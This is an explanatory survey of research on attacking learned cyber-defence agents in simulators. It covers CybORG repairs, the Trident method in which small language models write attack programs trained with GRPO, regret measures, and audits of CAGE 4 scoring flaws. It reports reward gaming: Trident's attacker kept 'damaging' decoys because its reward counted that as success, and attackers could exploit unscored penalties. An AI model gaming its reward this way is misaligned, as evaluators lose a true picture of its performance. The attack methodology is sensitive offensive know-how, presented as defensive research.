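Meijer had to repair parts of CybORG before an attacker could learn in it. In the simulator, a break-in sometimes leads directly to root access, but CybORG did not update the attacker's internal state to match. The attacker's observation showed root access, yet trying to use it returned an error. Meijer made the simulator carry out the missing escalation automatically. The observation also did not show when the defender had evicted the attacker from a machine, and Meijer corrected that. Neither repair gives the attacker implausible abilities. The first makes usable the root access that the attacker was already shown, and the second reports a lost connection, which a real intruder would probably notice.

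The first repair may still have made the operational server harder to defend. Breaking into that server gives superuser rights immediately, but B-line still spends a turn on escalation before it uses Impact, so the defender has two chances to respond after the break-in. If the automatic escalation applies there, the trained attacker can use Impact on the next turn, and the defender has only one chance. The defender had learned in the original simulator against the slower scripts, so some of its losses could come from the attack being one turn faster.

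Meijer didn't repair the faults that Emerson and colleagues found in the same simulator, some of which would have helped the defender. The servers Ent1 and Ent2 can each have only one kind of decoy, a fake Femitter file-transfer service, and because of a fault, this decoy can't be removed for the rest of the episode once the defender has placed it. Exploits also fail on some machines where they should work.

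Other faults favor the attacker. Detection is significantly less likely on certain machines because some break-ins are missing from the defender's observations. The attacker can't choose its exploit, because the simulator usually picks the highest-ranked one, but it can choose which machine to attack. Over two million steps, it could have learned to prefer machines where break-ins often go unseen. The faulty reward could have made this worse during the defender's training, because the defender would have had little reason to learn to prevent kinds of break-in that rarely led to a penalty.

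These faults may explain the diversion. The defender may have restored User2 because its observation showed an intruder there and nothing wrong on Ent1. That would be a reasonable decision based on bad information, and the attacker would have exploited a defect in the simulator's sensors that a real network might not have.

Researchers could check whether the compromise rate stays near 100% by using Meijer's method to train a defender and an attacker in the corrected simulator that Emerson and colleagues released. MiniCAGE, a faster reimplementation by Emerson and colleagues, would allow many more training runs, but it gives the defender only one decoy action per machine and automatically selects the strongest decoy. They used six pairs of scripted agents to confirm that MiniCAGE matches CAGE 2, and this test might not reveal differences that only a trained attacker would find.

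### Follow-up work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Meijer's experiment, and the thesis has not been peer reviewed. Its best-supported finding is that a defender with a nearly perfect record against two scripted attackers let a third attacker take over the operational server in 99.7% of episodes. Random variation between episodes can't explain a gap that large. The evidence for how much of the gap came from deception is much weaker.

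Later studies train attackers in related ways but don't repeat this test. Palmer and colleagues extend the double oracle method, which Tong and colleagues had applied to alert inspection, so that each side can use several learning algorithms to search for a best response. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) extends CAGE 4 so that teams of attackers can also learn, and investigates whether either side's peak performance is lower when both adapt at once. In both studies the defenders keep adapting to the attackers, whereas Meijer's defender was fixed. Masukawa and colleagues, like Meijer, attack defenders that have finished training. Their attackers are written as program code and run in CAGE 4 and a second simulator, CyberWheel.

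## Trident and its attack programs written by a language model

Meijer's attacker is a neural network, so Meijer had to work out its tactics by watching sample episodes. Trident, which Masukawa and colleagues published in August 2026, produces attackers as Python programs that people can read. One language model proposes a strategy and another turns it into a program, which then plays a full episode against a fixed defender. Masukawa and colleagues tested Trident against four defenders in CAGE 4 and one in CyberWheel.

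### From an attack log to a program

Each attack program starts from the log of an earlier attack. To collect these logs, Masukawa and colleagues ran hand-written attackers against learned defenders and recorded 10,000 episodes in CAGE 4 and 3,744 in CyberWheel. They held back 500 and 188 of these, respectively, for evaluation. The twelve attackers used in CAGE 4 were the official script, ten variants of it, and one that acts at random.

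The average CAGE 4 log is about 110,000 characters long. A simple parser shortens it by keeping every milestone, such as a successful break-in, and a random sample of the failures and scans. A language model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) then summarizes the result. The planner, a model with 7 billion parameters, reads the summary and writes a strategy in a fixed format. The coder, another model of that size, turns the strategy into a program. All three models are versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models that anyone can download, and training changes only the planner.

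A quick test then checks that the program runs. If it crashes, the coder receives the error message and can try to repair the program up to three times. The prompts list each attack action's requirements and effects. Training subtracts 10 points for each forbidden attempt to read the simulator's hidden records.

### CyberWheel

CyberWheel is a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents*, by its developers Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues (2024), criticizes existing simulators for taking the defender's observations directly from the state of the network, which makes the defender do a detector's job as well. In CyberWheel, each attack action generates an alert, and simulated detectors can drop the alert, add noise to it, or raise false alarms. For example, if malware on machine A breaks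 into machine B, one detector might miss it while another reports a break-in on machine C.

The scripted attacker follows a fixed sequence on each machine. It looks for machines that respond, scans for open ports, gathers information, gains higher privileges and then causes damage. For each step it selects a technique from Atomic Red Team, a public library of test attacks, that suits the machine's operating system and one of its known vulnerabilities. Each simulated step therefore corresponds to commands that could run on a real machine.

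Masukawa and colleagues used a network of 15 machines, with five workstations facing the internet, five internal workstations and five servers. The default attacker tries to disrupt every server, in the order it discovers them. The defender is a small neural network trained with PPO.

Unlike scores in the CAGE challenges, CyberWheel's scores can be strongly positive. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes the baseline reward for a network of the same size. The defender loses 20 points for placing a decoy machine, 1 point for removing one, and nothing for taking no action. It also loses points when the attacker compromises a real machine. Its only positive points come from attacks on decoys, each of which earns a large reward.

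The Trident defender averaged 4,574.59 points over 100 steps against the default attacker, or about 46 points a step. If the same reward scheme applied, the default attacker must have spent much of each episode attacking decoys. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cautions that results in CyberWheel depend on the scenario and on assumptions about the detectors.

### What a program can change

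In CAGE 4, a Trident program modifies FiniteStateRedAgent, the official scripted attacker. The script assigns each machine to one of nine states, based on how much information it has about the machine and how much control it has over it. On each turn, it picks a machine and chooses an action at random, using fixed probabilities for that machine's state.

A Trident program can change these probabilities, the priority given to machines in each state, and how the attacker updates its records after an observation. It can't add new actions or change what an action does. When several attackers are active on the network, they all run the same program.

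Even these changes leave plenty of room for a stronger attack. Rice and colleagues report the script's default behavior when the attacker has root access to a machine but has not yet searched its subnet. It searches the subnet half the time, uses Impact a quarter of the time, and degrades the machine's services the remaining quarter. Only Impact and degrading services lower the defender's score directly, so a program could do more damage by searching less. Rice and colleagues wrote such an attacker by hand in the same format.

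In CyberWheel, a program replaces only the rule that selects the next target. The sequence of steps against each machine stays the same.

### One decision per episode

Meijer's attacker chose an action on every turn. Trident's planner makes a single decision, before the episode begins, and receives a single reward at the end. This makes the planner's task a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which an agent sees some information (the context), makes one choice and receives a reward, and the choice has no effect on later contexts. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Here the context C is the summary of an earlier attack and the choice is a program c. Training searches for planner weights θ that maximize

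J(θ) = E[R(c)], with c drawn from π_θ(c | C),

where R(c) is the reward for running the program and the average also covers chance events in the network and the defender's random choices.

The main advantage of using attack programs is that they require far fewer language model calls. Training against one CAGE 4 defender took 150 updates, each with two logs and eight programs per log, so the planner wrote strategies for 2,400 programs. Those programs played 1.2 million turns, and a language model that chose every action would have had to make a decision on each turn.

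The program can still react during an episode, for example by switching targets after a failure. But the planner can't revise the program mid-episode, and a single reward doesn't show which part of the program produced it.

The reward comes from the program's own log, not from the defender's score. For a program that runs, it is

R = Σ q_e · n_e + (2/T) · N − Σ s_f · m_f,

limited to a fixed range. Here n_e counts milestones of type e, N is the total number of milestones, m_f counts mistakes of type f, and T is the length of the episode. In CAGE 4, the weights q are 0.05 for a scan, 0.1 for an ordinary user's access, 0.3 for root access and 0.2 for Impact. The penalties s are 0.1 for a failed break-in and 0.05 for an invalid action.

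For example, a program might make 20 scans, gain ordinary access 10 times and root access 8 times, and use Impact 15 times. These actions earn 1.0 + 1.0 + 2.4 + 3.0 = 7.4 points. The middle term adds 53 × 2/500, or about 0.2. Twelve failed break-ins and four invalid actions subtract 1.4, so the reward is about 6.2. A program that still crashes after its repairs receives −5, below the −1 minimum for a program that runs.

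Masukawa and colleagues checked that this reward tracks damage to the defender. In CAGE 4, its correlation with the defender's score was between −0.87 and −0.94, depending on the defender. In CyberWheel the correlation was weaker, at −0.73.

### Scoring each program against its group

The planner learns through group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that earlier researchers used to train language models on mathematics. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids this by generating a group of G answers to the same prompt and comparing each reward with the others. The advantage of program i is

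A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where r_i is its reward and std is the standard deviation. Training makes strategies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Trident uses groups of eight, but this example uses four. Suppose four programs receive rewards of 9, 5, 3 and −5, the last because it crashed. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 5.1, so the advantages are 1.18, 0.39, 0 and −1.57. The strategy behind the crashed program gets the largest adjustment, even if it was sensible and the coder only made a typing error.

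If the coder repairs the crashed program and it earns 3, the mean rises to 5, the standard deviation falls to about 2.4, and the advantages become 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The best strategy now has the advantage with the largest magnitude, and the program that earned 5 no longer gets a positive advantage just because another program crashed.

Like PPO, GRPO limits the size of each update. If ρ_i is the probability of program i under the updated planner divided by its probability under the previous one, training maximizes the average of

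(1/G) · Σ min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · D_KL.

The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a good program has become 1 + ε times as likely, making it more likely brings no further gain in that update. D_KL measures how far the planner has moved from a frozen copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The formula treats the whole program as the planner's output, although the frozen coder writes the code. Each program runs only once, so a favorable network or a few lucky break-ins can raise its advantage.

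### Results against five defenders

Among the CAGE 4 defenders, GNN is a retrained version of KEEP, which represents the network as a graph of connected machines. HMARL3 and HMARL4 are hierarchical. They divide the work into smaller tasks and use either expert rules or another learned policy to choose among those tasks. HMARL3's score matches that of H-MARL Expert, the version with expert rules, so HMARL4 is presumably the fully learned version. In MARL, five defenders each learn from their own observations.

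Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner against each defender. The table shows the defender's average return, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The CAGE 4 scores come from 500 episodes of 500 steps and the CyberWheel scores from 188 episodes of 100 steps, with three independent runs of each.

| Defender | Default attacker | PPO attacker | Untrained planner | GPT-4o as planner | Trident |
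|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | −202.34 | −311.11 | −498.74 | −351.43 | −2083.68 |
| HMARL3 | −132.63 | −271.88 | −598.09 | −191.56 | −849.85 |
| HMARL4 | −940.87 | −314.52 | −1701.01 | −844.99 | −2241.72 |
| MARL | −171.09 | −262.13 | −435.84 | −323.91 | −1716.73 |
| CyberWheel | 4574.59 | −66.35 | 2107.84 | 1919.31 | 35.70 |

In CAGE 4, Trident did far more damage to all four defenders than any other attacker did. Its default score for HMARL3 is credible because Rice and colleagues got a similar result when they ran the released H-MARL Expert defender themselves.

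The untrained planner used the same 7-billion-parameter model and prompts as the trained planner, but without reinforcement learning. It caused about 65% of the trained planner's additional loss against HMARL3 and about 58% against HMARL4, but only about 16% against GNN and 17% against MARL. HMARL3 and HMARL4 were therefore vulnerable to an attacker that a small language model could write without reinforcement learning, while most of the damage to GNN and MARL depended on that training.

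The comparison favored the untrained planner and GPT-4o in one respect, because their scores include only programs that ran successfully, while Trident's also include its failures. This makes Trident's lead over them more convincing than it appears from the scores alone.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did less damage than the untrained 7-billion-parameter planner in all four CAGE 4 tests. Masukawa and colleagues attribute this to their prompts, which they had developed around the smaller model and lacked the resources to retune. The result therefore doesn't show that small models make better attackers than large ones. More capable models than GPT-4o were also available when Trident appeared.

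Asking the untrained planner to reason step by step also made it weaker in CAGE 4, where the average increase in the defenders' losses fell from 183% to 52%.

### How the 628% average is formed

Masukawa and colleagues report in their abstract that Trident degrades the CAGE 4 defenders' performance by 628% on average. For each defender, they divided the additional loss by the loss against the default attacker. The result can exceed 100% because the defenders' returns are negative and have no obvious lower limit.

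| Defender | Default loss | Additional loss against Trident | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 202.34 | 1881.34 | 929.79% |
| HMARL3 | 132.63 | 717.22 | 540.78% |
| HMARL4 | 940.87 | 1300.85 | 138.26% |
| MARL | 171.09 | 1545.64 | 903.43% |

The headline figure is the plain average of the last column:

(929.79 + 540.78 + 138.26 + 903.43) / 4 ≈ 628.07.

The average percentage increase is a poor measure of the damage because each defender has a different baseline. HMARL4 lost almost twice as many additional points as HMARL3, but its percentage increase is only about a quarter as large because it was already doing badly against the default attacker. Adding all four defenders' losses together before calculating the percentage gives an increase of 376%.

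Either figure represents a large drop. But the percentages are a poor way to rank the defenders by robustness, because a defender that scores very well against the default attacker can show a huge percentage increase after losing relatively few points. The additional points lost are easier to compare because all four defenders play under the same scoring rules.

### The plain PPO attacker

The headline also omits that a simpler method did slightly better than Trident in CyberWheel. Masukawa and colleagues used PPO, without a language model, to train a conventional attacker against each fixed defender. In CyberWheel, this attacker reduced the defender's score to −66.35, compared with 35.70 for Trident, so this result did not require a language model. The difference of about 102 points is small compared with the default score of 4,574.59.

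Both CyberWheel scores are also hard to interpret as damage. Under the baseline reward that Mukherjee and colleagues describe, even an attacker that did nothing would eliminate the defender's positive score. A defender that placed three decoys nobody touched would score −60, close to the defender's actual result against the PPO attacker. Trident's 99% reduction therefore shows that the attacker mostly stopped earning points for the defender by hitting decoys, but not how many real servers it disrupted.

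In CAGE 4 the PPO attacker was much weaker than Trident. HMARL4 lost only 314.52 points against it, compared with 940.87 against the default attacker. This suggests that the PPO attacker's training had stalled. It could choose its own targets and actions, so in principle it could have learned to imitate the default script, and a good approximation of the best response should do at least about as much damage as that script.

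The PPO attacker trained for 4 million steps against each defender, while Trident used 1.2 million steps in CAGE 4. Trident also learned from recorded logs, but its 150 updates used two logs each, so it could have used at most 300 logs, or 150,000 steps if each log covers a full episode. Masukawa and colleagues argue that too little training is therefore unlikely to explain the PPO attacker's weaker results.

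Its setup may explain them instead. The attacker had to choose from a long list of combinations of actions and machines, many of them invalid at any given time. The training program slightly penalized invalid choices but left them on the list. Meijer's attacker had similar trouble with invalid actions until it practiced against a passive defender, but Masukawa and colleagues do not describe any such practice.

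Trident started with several advantages. Its models had learned about computers and programming from large amounts of text, its prompts explained the attack actions, and its programs modified a script that could already attack. In CAGE 4, this combination outperformed one fairly simple PPO attacker. A PPO attacker that started as a copy of the default script would be a better comparison, because any improvement would then come from learning to exploit the defender.

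### The strategies

Masukawa and colleagues give one example strategy from each simulator. In CAGE 4, the planner proposed spending less time on discovery and more on machines the attacker already partly or fully controlled. Compared with machines the attacker had only found or scanned, the program gave three times the priority to those where it had root access and twice the priority to those where it had ordinary user access. The default script treats all these machines equally.

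Returning to a compromised machine helps the attacker because the defender loses points each time Impact or service degradation succeeds. An attacker that keeps exploring may eventually control more of the network, but it gives the defender time to respond before it does much damage. Returning to the same machine relies on the scoring rules and on the defender being slow to restore machines. Unlike Meijer's diversion, it doesn't obviously involve misleading the defender.

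In CyberWheel, the planner noted that the default attacker kept targeting the same machine and could not recognize decoys. The resulting program counts a failure when it finds no services on a target, and after three failures it switches to another. This rule doesn't require identifying decoys, and it may occasionally cause the program to abandon a real machine.

Masukawa and colleagues go too far, in the case of CAGE 4, when they describe both behaviors as novel discoveries that fixed scripts fail to uncover. One of the hand-written attack scripts that produced the training logs already gave ten times the normal priority to machines where it had root access. Another stopped trying to break into a machine after three failures, which resembles the CyberWheel strategy. The planner's input included summaries of attacks by these scripts, so it may have learned from them to return to compromised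 machines.

There is better evidence that the CyberWheel strategy is new. None of the hand-written strategies for that simulator counts failures, and Masukawa and colleagues trained the CyberWheel planner only on logs from CyberWheel. But they set the goal of avoiding decoys by deducting 0.5 points from the attacker's reward for each interaction with one. When they removed this penalty, both the attacker's reward and the defender's score rose. The attacker kept "damaging" decoys because its reward counted this as success, while the defender earned points for fooling it.

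This ablation (a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes) matters to anyone who trains attackers to test a defender. If the attacker's reward counts damage to fake machines, the attacker may get better at earning points but worse at finding weaknesses, and an evaluator who looked only at the rising reward would miss the problem.

### What the other parts contribute

Masukawa and colleagues also tested two parts of Trident against HMARL3 and trained three attackers for each version. The table shows the defender's average return in each run.

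| Version | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | −843.43 | −856.35 | −849.76 | −849.85 |
| No efficiency bonus | −884.68 | −855.80 | −767.61 | −836.03 |
| No repair of crashed programs | −646.04 | −1358.14 | −741.14 | −915.11 |

The Trident paper concludes that repair is indispensable because the results vary so much without it. This is reasonable for a researcher who wants reliable training, and it fits the GRPO example, where one crash distorted the advantages of all four programs. But an intruder who can train several attackers needs only the best one, so they might not consider repair indispensable. The run that reduced HMARL3's score to −1358.14 had no repair step. That run also shows that HMARL3's worst-case value is at least 500 points lower than Trident's main result suggests.

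The evidence for the efficiency bonus, the middle term of the reward, is weak. Masukawa and colleagues say that it encourages faster attacks and makes training more stable. But CAGE 4 episodes always last 500 steps, so the formula adds 0.004 points per milestone whether the milestone comes early or late. This is less than a tenth of the reward for even a simple scan. The wider spread without the bonus could easily be chance, since there were only three runs of each version.

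### Limitations and the decision to publish

Masukawa and colleagues name two main limitations. Trident relies on prompts and log parsers that they wrote for each simulator, and its reward depends on each simulator's log format and available actions. Moving Trident to a new simulator would require adjusting the prompts, parsers and reward by hand. They also tested CyberWheel only on the 15-machine network, although the simulator can handle more than 100,000 machines.

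An intruder using the method against a real company would face these limitations too. As with Meijer's attack, the intruder would also need a copy of the defender and a good simulation of the network. The computing requirements are more modest. Masukawa and colleagues used three high-end graphics processors, two to train the planner and one to run the other models.

The Trident paper acknowledges that publishing the method is risky because it shows that small, freely available models can produce effective attacks on learned defenders. It predicts that this risk will grow as simulators become more realistic. It argues for publishing anyway because defenders can't safely assume that attackers won't develop similar methods on their own. Publishing exposes the weakness now and gives researchers automated attackers for training stronger defenders, which the paper considers better than waiting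 until someone uses such an attack on a real network.

The case is fairly strong for the current version. Trident's programs set priorities and choose targets inside two research simulators, which carry out the simulated break-ins. Someone who downloaded the code would still lack working exploits for a real network. The training method is easier to reuse than the programs, but its main components, GRPO and open-weight language models, were already public.

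## Whether a lower score shows an exploited defender

A trained attacker can lower a defender's score by finding a flaw in that defender's policy or by finding a better way to attack the network that would lower any defender's score. Trident's main CAGE 4 results don't show which happened, because each trained attacker faced only the defender it had practiced against. The difference affects what a developer should do next, because retraining can correct a flawed policy but can't do much about an attack that no policy could stop with the same sensors and recovery actions.

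### Regret against an attacker

Regret is the best available defender's return against an attacker minus this defender's return against the same attacker:

Regret(b, r) = max J(b′, r) − J(b, r), taken over all b′ in D,

where D is a set of defenders, including b, that receive the same observations and can take the same actions. If b is the best defender in the set, its regret is zero, however badly it scores.

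In this invented example, defenders A and B both score −100 against the usual script. A developer then trains two attackers, X and Y, against A.

| Attacker | A's return | B's return | A's regret | B's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −600 | −580 | 20 | 0 |
| Y | −600 | −150 | 450 | 0 |

Both attackers lower A's score by 500 points. X does almost as much damage to B, so most of A's loss to X comes from the strength of the attack. B defends well against Y, so A could have done much better against Y and has a flaw worth fixing. Training an attacker only to lower A's score rewards X and Y equally, and the developer can't tell from A's score which kind of attack the training has found.

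Measured regret depends on which defenders are in the set. Without B, A's regret would be zero against both attackers. A test with only a few defenders therefore gives a minimum for regret, which adding a better defender could raise. Including a defender with extra information can inflate measured regret. If B could see exactly which machines the attacker held, its higher score might come from that information rather than better decisions.

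Comparison with a specialist can also be unfair. If two attackers behave identically for 50 turns and then strike different servers, a defender trained against one of them can protect the right server in advance. No single defender can match both specialists, so some regret is unavoidable when the defender doesn't know which attacker it faces.

### A hand-written attacker in CAGE 4

Rice and colleagues built tools to study what a human supervisor adds to a learned defender, but found they first had to establish what a CAGE 4 score measures. They audited KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two CAGE 4 defenders with released code and checkpoints. They ran both on the same 100 environment seeds, against the official scripted attacker and against their own attacker, Wrecker.

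Wrecker is a modified version of the official script in the same format as a Trident program, but the researchers chose its numbers by hand, without any search or language model. In a subnet it has not yet searched, Wrecker tries to break into a scanned machine 80% of the time instead of 50%. After gaining an ordinary user's access, it escalates 90% of the time instead of 50%. With root access, it chooses Impact or service degradation 95% of the time instead of 50%. When choosing a target, it also puts 64% of the weight on machines where it already has root access.

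| Attacker | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | KEEP's regret relative to H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official script | −187.32 | −136.43 | 50.89 |
| Wrecker | −1115.65 | −842.76 | 272.89 |

Both defenders lost about six times as much to Wrecker as to the official script. KEEP lost 928 more points and H-MARL Expert lost 706 more. With only these two defenders to compare, about 222 points of KEEP's additional loss count as increased regret, since H-MARL Expert also lost the other 706.

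Wrecker's design also suggests that it is simply a stronger attacker, because it makes more use of the two actions that directly lower the defender's score. In their supervision experiments, the auditors also ran KEEP against intermediate versions of the attacker. KEEP scored −316.62 against a version with Wrecker's action probabilities but the official script's way of choosing targets. Putting 16% of the weight on machines with root access lowered its score to −539.17, and 32% lowered it to −773.08. Returning to captured machines therefore accounts for most of the damage, and it would lower the score of any defender that is slow to restore them.

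The two defenders could still share a flaw. Both trained against the official script, which often moves on from a captured machine to look for others, so their training did little to teach them to restore captured machines quickly. If they share this flaw, comparing them would not reveal it.

Rice and colleagues wrote a simple rule with perfect information, which reads the simulator's true state and restores compromised machines. Its score against Wrecker, calculated from the percentages they report, is about −275, which is about 840 points better than KEEP's and 570 better than H-MARL Expert's. The attack can therefore be contained, but these gaps are not regret as defined above, because the learned defenders don't have access to the true state.

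The missing information may explain much of the gap. In the same study, a supervisory rule that assisted KEEP against Wrecker kept a list of machines with unresolved alerts. Counted at each step, the attacker held only 27.9% of the listed machines, and the list missed 52% of the machines the attacker held. A learned policy might combine alerts more effectively than the list does, but it can't restore a machine in time if nothing suggests that the machine is compromised.

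### Wrecker and Trident compared

Wrecker did about as much damage to H-MARL Expert as Trident's trained attacker did. Masukawa and colleagues report that this defender scored −849.85 against Trident's attacker and −842.76 against Wrecker. Rice and colleagues repeated the Wrecker test with different policy seeds and got an average of −883.09 over six runs. An attacker designed without reference to H-MARL Expert can therefore cause a loss this large, so Trident's score is not evidence that training found a flaw specific to that defender.

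The graph-based defender scored −2083.68 against Trident, almost 1,000 points worse than KEEP's score against Wrecker. The gap could reflect a flaw that Trident learned to exploit in training, but the two studies used different versions of KEEP. Rice and colleagues ran the released checkpoint, whereas Masukawa and colleagues retrained KEEP from its public code. The checkpoint in the Trident repository also records a larger network and different training settings from those in the Trident paper, and nothing in the repository confirms that this checkpoint produced the published score.

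The H-MARL comparison has fewer confounding differences because the H-MARL files in the Trident repository are identical to the released ones. The test procedures still differ for both defenders, including in the number of episodes and the network layouts.

There is an indirect argument that some of the retrained KEEP's loss came from its own policy. If Trident came close to the best possible attack on H-MARL Expert, then no attacker could push H-MARL Expert much below −850, including the one that held the retrained KEEP to −2083.68. The retrained KEEP's regret against that attacker would then be at least 1,200 points.

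The weak step is the assumption about Trident's training. In one run without its code-repair step, Trident lowered H-MARL Expert's score to −1358.14, so its main result was far from the best attack. Using that lower score reduces the minimum regret to about 725 points, and a stronger attack would reduce it further.

Trident's strategy also overlaps with Wrecker's. Trident's example program puts 60 of its 140 priority points (43%) on root access, compared with 32% and 64% in the versions of Wrecker. Training seems to have produced at least part of the same general strategy that the auditors wrote by hand.

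### Lost points that don't reflect the network

A score can also fall when nothing on the simulated network gets worse. CAGE 4's published reward tables list no penalty for Restore, but Rice and colleagues found that the simulator deducts 1 point from the team's score every time a defender requests one. A Restore takes five steps. If the defender requests another action during those steps, the simulator discards the request without an error message, but it still deducts the point if the discarded request was for a Restore. A defender that requested Restore on five steps in a row would therefore lose 5 points for a single completed Restore.

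KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid this by checking whether an agent is busy before sending it an action. The benchmark's documented observation doesn't show whether an agent is busy, so other defenders may not know to wait. When the researchers switched off H-MARL Expert's check, its score fell from −136.43 to −282.41, even though the simulator carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes. Switching off KEEP's check lowered its score by 99.58 points, and extra Restore charges account for essentially all of that loss.

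An attacker trained to minimize the return could take advantage of these penalties by setting off alarms that prompt a defender without the check to make useless Restore requests. The score would fall as if the attack had worked, although the discarded requests had no effect on any machine.

The charge also makes better decisions look worse. In one test, a different supervisory rule read the simulator's true state and, whenever a machine was compromised, overrode KEEP to request a Restore of that machine. KEEP with this rule scored −520.29 against the official script, 333 points worse than KEEP alone. When the researchers changed the rule to wait for busy agents, the simulator carried out exactly the same actions as before, but the combined score was within the margin of error of KEEP's own.

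Even defenders that wait for their agents lose points for every Restore they complete. Against the official script, KEEP requests about 77 Restores per episode, and the penalty makes up 41.4% of its loss. H-MARL Expert requests about 37, and the penalty makes up 27.3% of its loss. The difference in penalties accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between the two defenders. Based on these scores, an operator who doesn't mind restoring machines would have little reason to prefer H-MARL Expert.

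The charge matters much less against Wrecker, where it makes up 6.6% of KEEP's loss and 4.9% of H-MARL Expert's, so it can't explain the large drops. It does affect percentage comparisons. KEEP's loss to Wrecker is 6.0 times its loss to the official script with the charge included, and about 9.5 times without it. The additional loss in points hardly changes, from 928 to about 932, so it is safer to compare.

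The simulator also discards any action an attacker chooses while an earlier one is still running. Breaking into a service takes four steps, so an attacker that chose a new action on every step would lose the next three. The official script waits for each action to finish, as do the variants that Rice and colleagues ran. An attacker trained from scratch might not, so its weak results could reflect wasted actions rather than a robust defender.

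### Identical defenders with different scores

A learned policy usually assigns a probability to each action and samples one. CAGE 4's evaluation script fixes the random seed for the network and the attacker but not for these choices, so the same defender can get different scores in two runs on the same seeds. One different action early in an episode may send the attacker to another machine and change the rest of the episode.

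To measure this effect, the auditors ran KEEP several times on each of the 100 seeds. Against the official script, scores on the same seed had a standard deviation of 59.39 points, while the underlying difference between seeds had a standard deviation of 21.03. The share of the variance that comes from the policy's own choices is

59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) ≈ 88.9%.

The average over 100 episodes then has a standard error of √(59.39² + 21.03²) / 10, or about 6.3 points. In the audit, two runs of the same KEEP checkpoint differed by as much as 14.9 points. First and second place on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart, so if those entries vary as much as KEEP, their order could easily be due to chance.

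Wrecker makes the scores more variable as well as lower. The standard error for KEEP rises to 32.4 points, and repeated runs differed by up to 89.3 points. A drop of 928 points is still far too large to be chance. KEEP's regret relative to H-MARL Expert is also hard to dismiss as chance, since the two defenders' average scores over six runs each differ by about 260 points.

How a policy picks its actions can affect its score more than chance does. If KEEP always takes its most probable action, it scores −552.22 against the official script instead of −187.32. A reader who compares one paper's score against an ordinary attacker with another paper's score against a new attacker could mistake this difference for a successful attack.

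### What a published score should disclose

Rice and colleagues ask anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 score to disclose five things:

- which checkpoint and code version produced the score, and whether the checkpoint is the released one or a retrained copy,
- how the policy picked its actions, the seeds, the number of episodes, and what any reported spread measures,
- what the score counts, by what rule and in which scenario,
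- which attacker the defender faced,
- whether action counts refer to requests or completed actions, how many Restores the defender requested and completed, and whether every agent's actions went through the part of the simulator that charges for them.

The first four items are standard good practice in reinforcement learning, but none of the five comparison tables examined, from 2024 to 2026, provides all of them. Trident's tables list the attackers and label the reported spread as the spread between three runs. For the retrained KEEP against the official script, that spread is only 1.42 points, and a reader could confuse it with the much larger spread between episodes.

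The scoring rule also affects measures other than the return. KEEP's Restores hit a compromised machine 45.6% of the time according to the simulator's true state. If a Restore counts as correct whenever the machine has an unresolved alert, the same Restores are correct 71.6% of the time. A study that reported only "recovery precision" could make KEEP look much better or worse than another defender through its choice of rule.

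The checklist would make scores comparable, but it doesn't require a second defender, so a paper could disclose everything on it without showing whether its attacker exploited a flaw or was just strong.

### Unfamiliar networks and attackers

One way to isolate a flaw in a defender is to change something that shouldn't make the task harder. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, report that reordering the machines in CAGE 2's network makes existing defenders do worse in the same scenario. Reordering doesn't change what the attacker or the machines can do, so a defender that identified machines by their role could score just as well. The best achievable return stays the same, so the whole loss is increased regret.

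Their conclusion that such a defender learns nothing meaningful about the scenario goes too far, because the policy may have learned what each machine does but tied that knowledge to a fixed position in its input. An intruder can't normally reorder a defender's inputs, so the result is good evidence of a flaw but doesn't by itself show how anyone could exploit it.

Switching from one scripted attacker to another is a less controlled test, because the new script may be stronger or weaker. Wolk and colleagues' CAGE 2 defenders did worse against an unfamiliar strategy that was less efficient than the ones they had trained against, which points to a flaw in the defenders. Ramamurthy and Dhir criticize an earlier graph-based defender by Nyberg and Johnson for training only against the Meander attacker, and they train their own defenders against several attackers and on several network layouts.

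KEEP doesn't always score worse against an unfamiliar script. Rice and colleagues ran the released checkpoint against eight hand-written attackers from the Trident project. KEEP lost fewer points to seven of them than to the official script, with scores between −98.52 and −165.87, and slightly more to the eighth, with a score of −205.66. Its defense therefore doesn't depend on every detail of the official script. However, most of these attackers may be weak, and a better defender might have lost only 50 points to them. Without other defenders for comparison, these scores don't show that KEEP has low regret.

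### Important servers that the reward leaves out

A defender can also leave part of the network exposed without losing any points. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) used a version of CAGE 2 with three extra servers, for authentication, a database and a public website. They left these servers out of the defender's reward to study what happens when an operator's priorities differ from that reward.

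One defender trained with PPO against an attacker that switched at random between the ordinary targets and the three new servers, and was then tested against an attacker that went after the new servers. It earned the highest reward of all the defenders by protecting the operational server, but the new servers suffered about as much damage as under a defender that only monitored the network. Seeing attacks on the new servers during training had not helped the PPO defender protect them, because losing them did not lower its reward.

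The researchers deliberately built this weakness into the reward, so the experiment doesn't show how often real developers make such a mistake. But the PPO defender could have done better with the same observations and actions. New defenders trained with a bonus for protecting the servers protected them much better and kept most of their original reward. In larger networks of up to 61 machines, the bonus largely stopped working and the defenders neglected these servers again.

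Mujtaba and colleagues also found that defenders with the strongest bonus for keeping all three servers available earned less of the original reward than the plain PPO defender when a different attacker went after the ordinary targets. An evaluator using only the original reward would call this regret, but an operator who depends on the three servers might accept the lower score.

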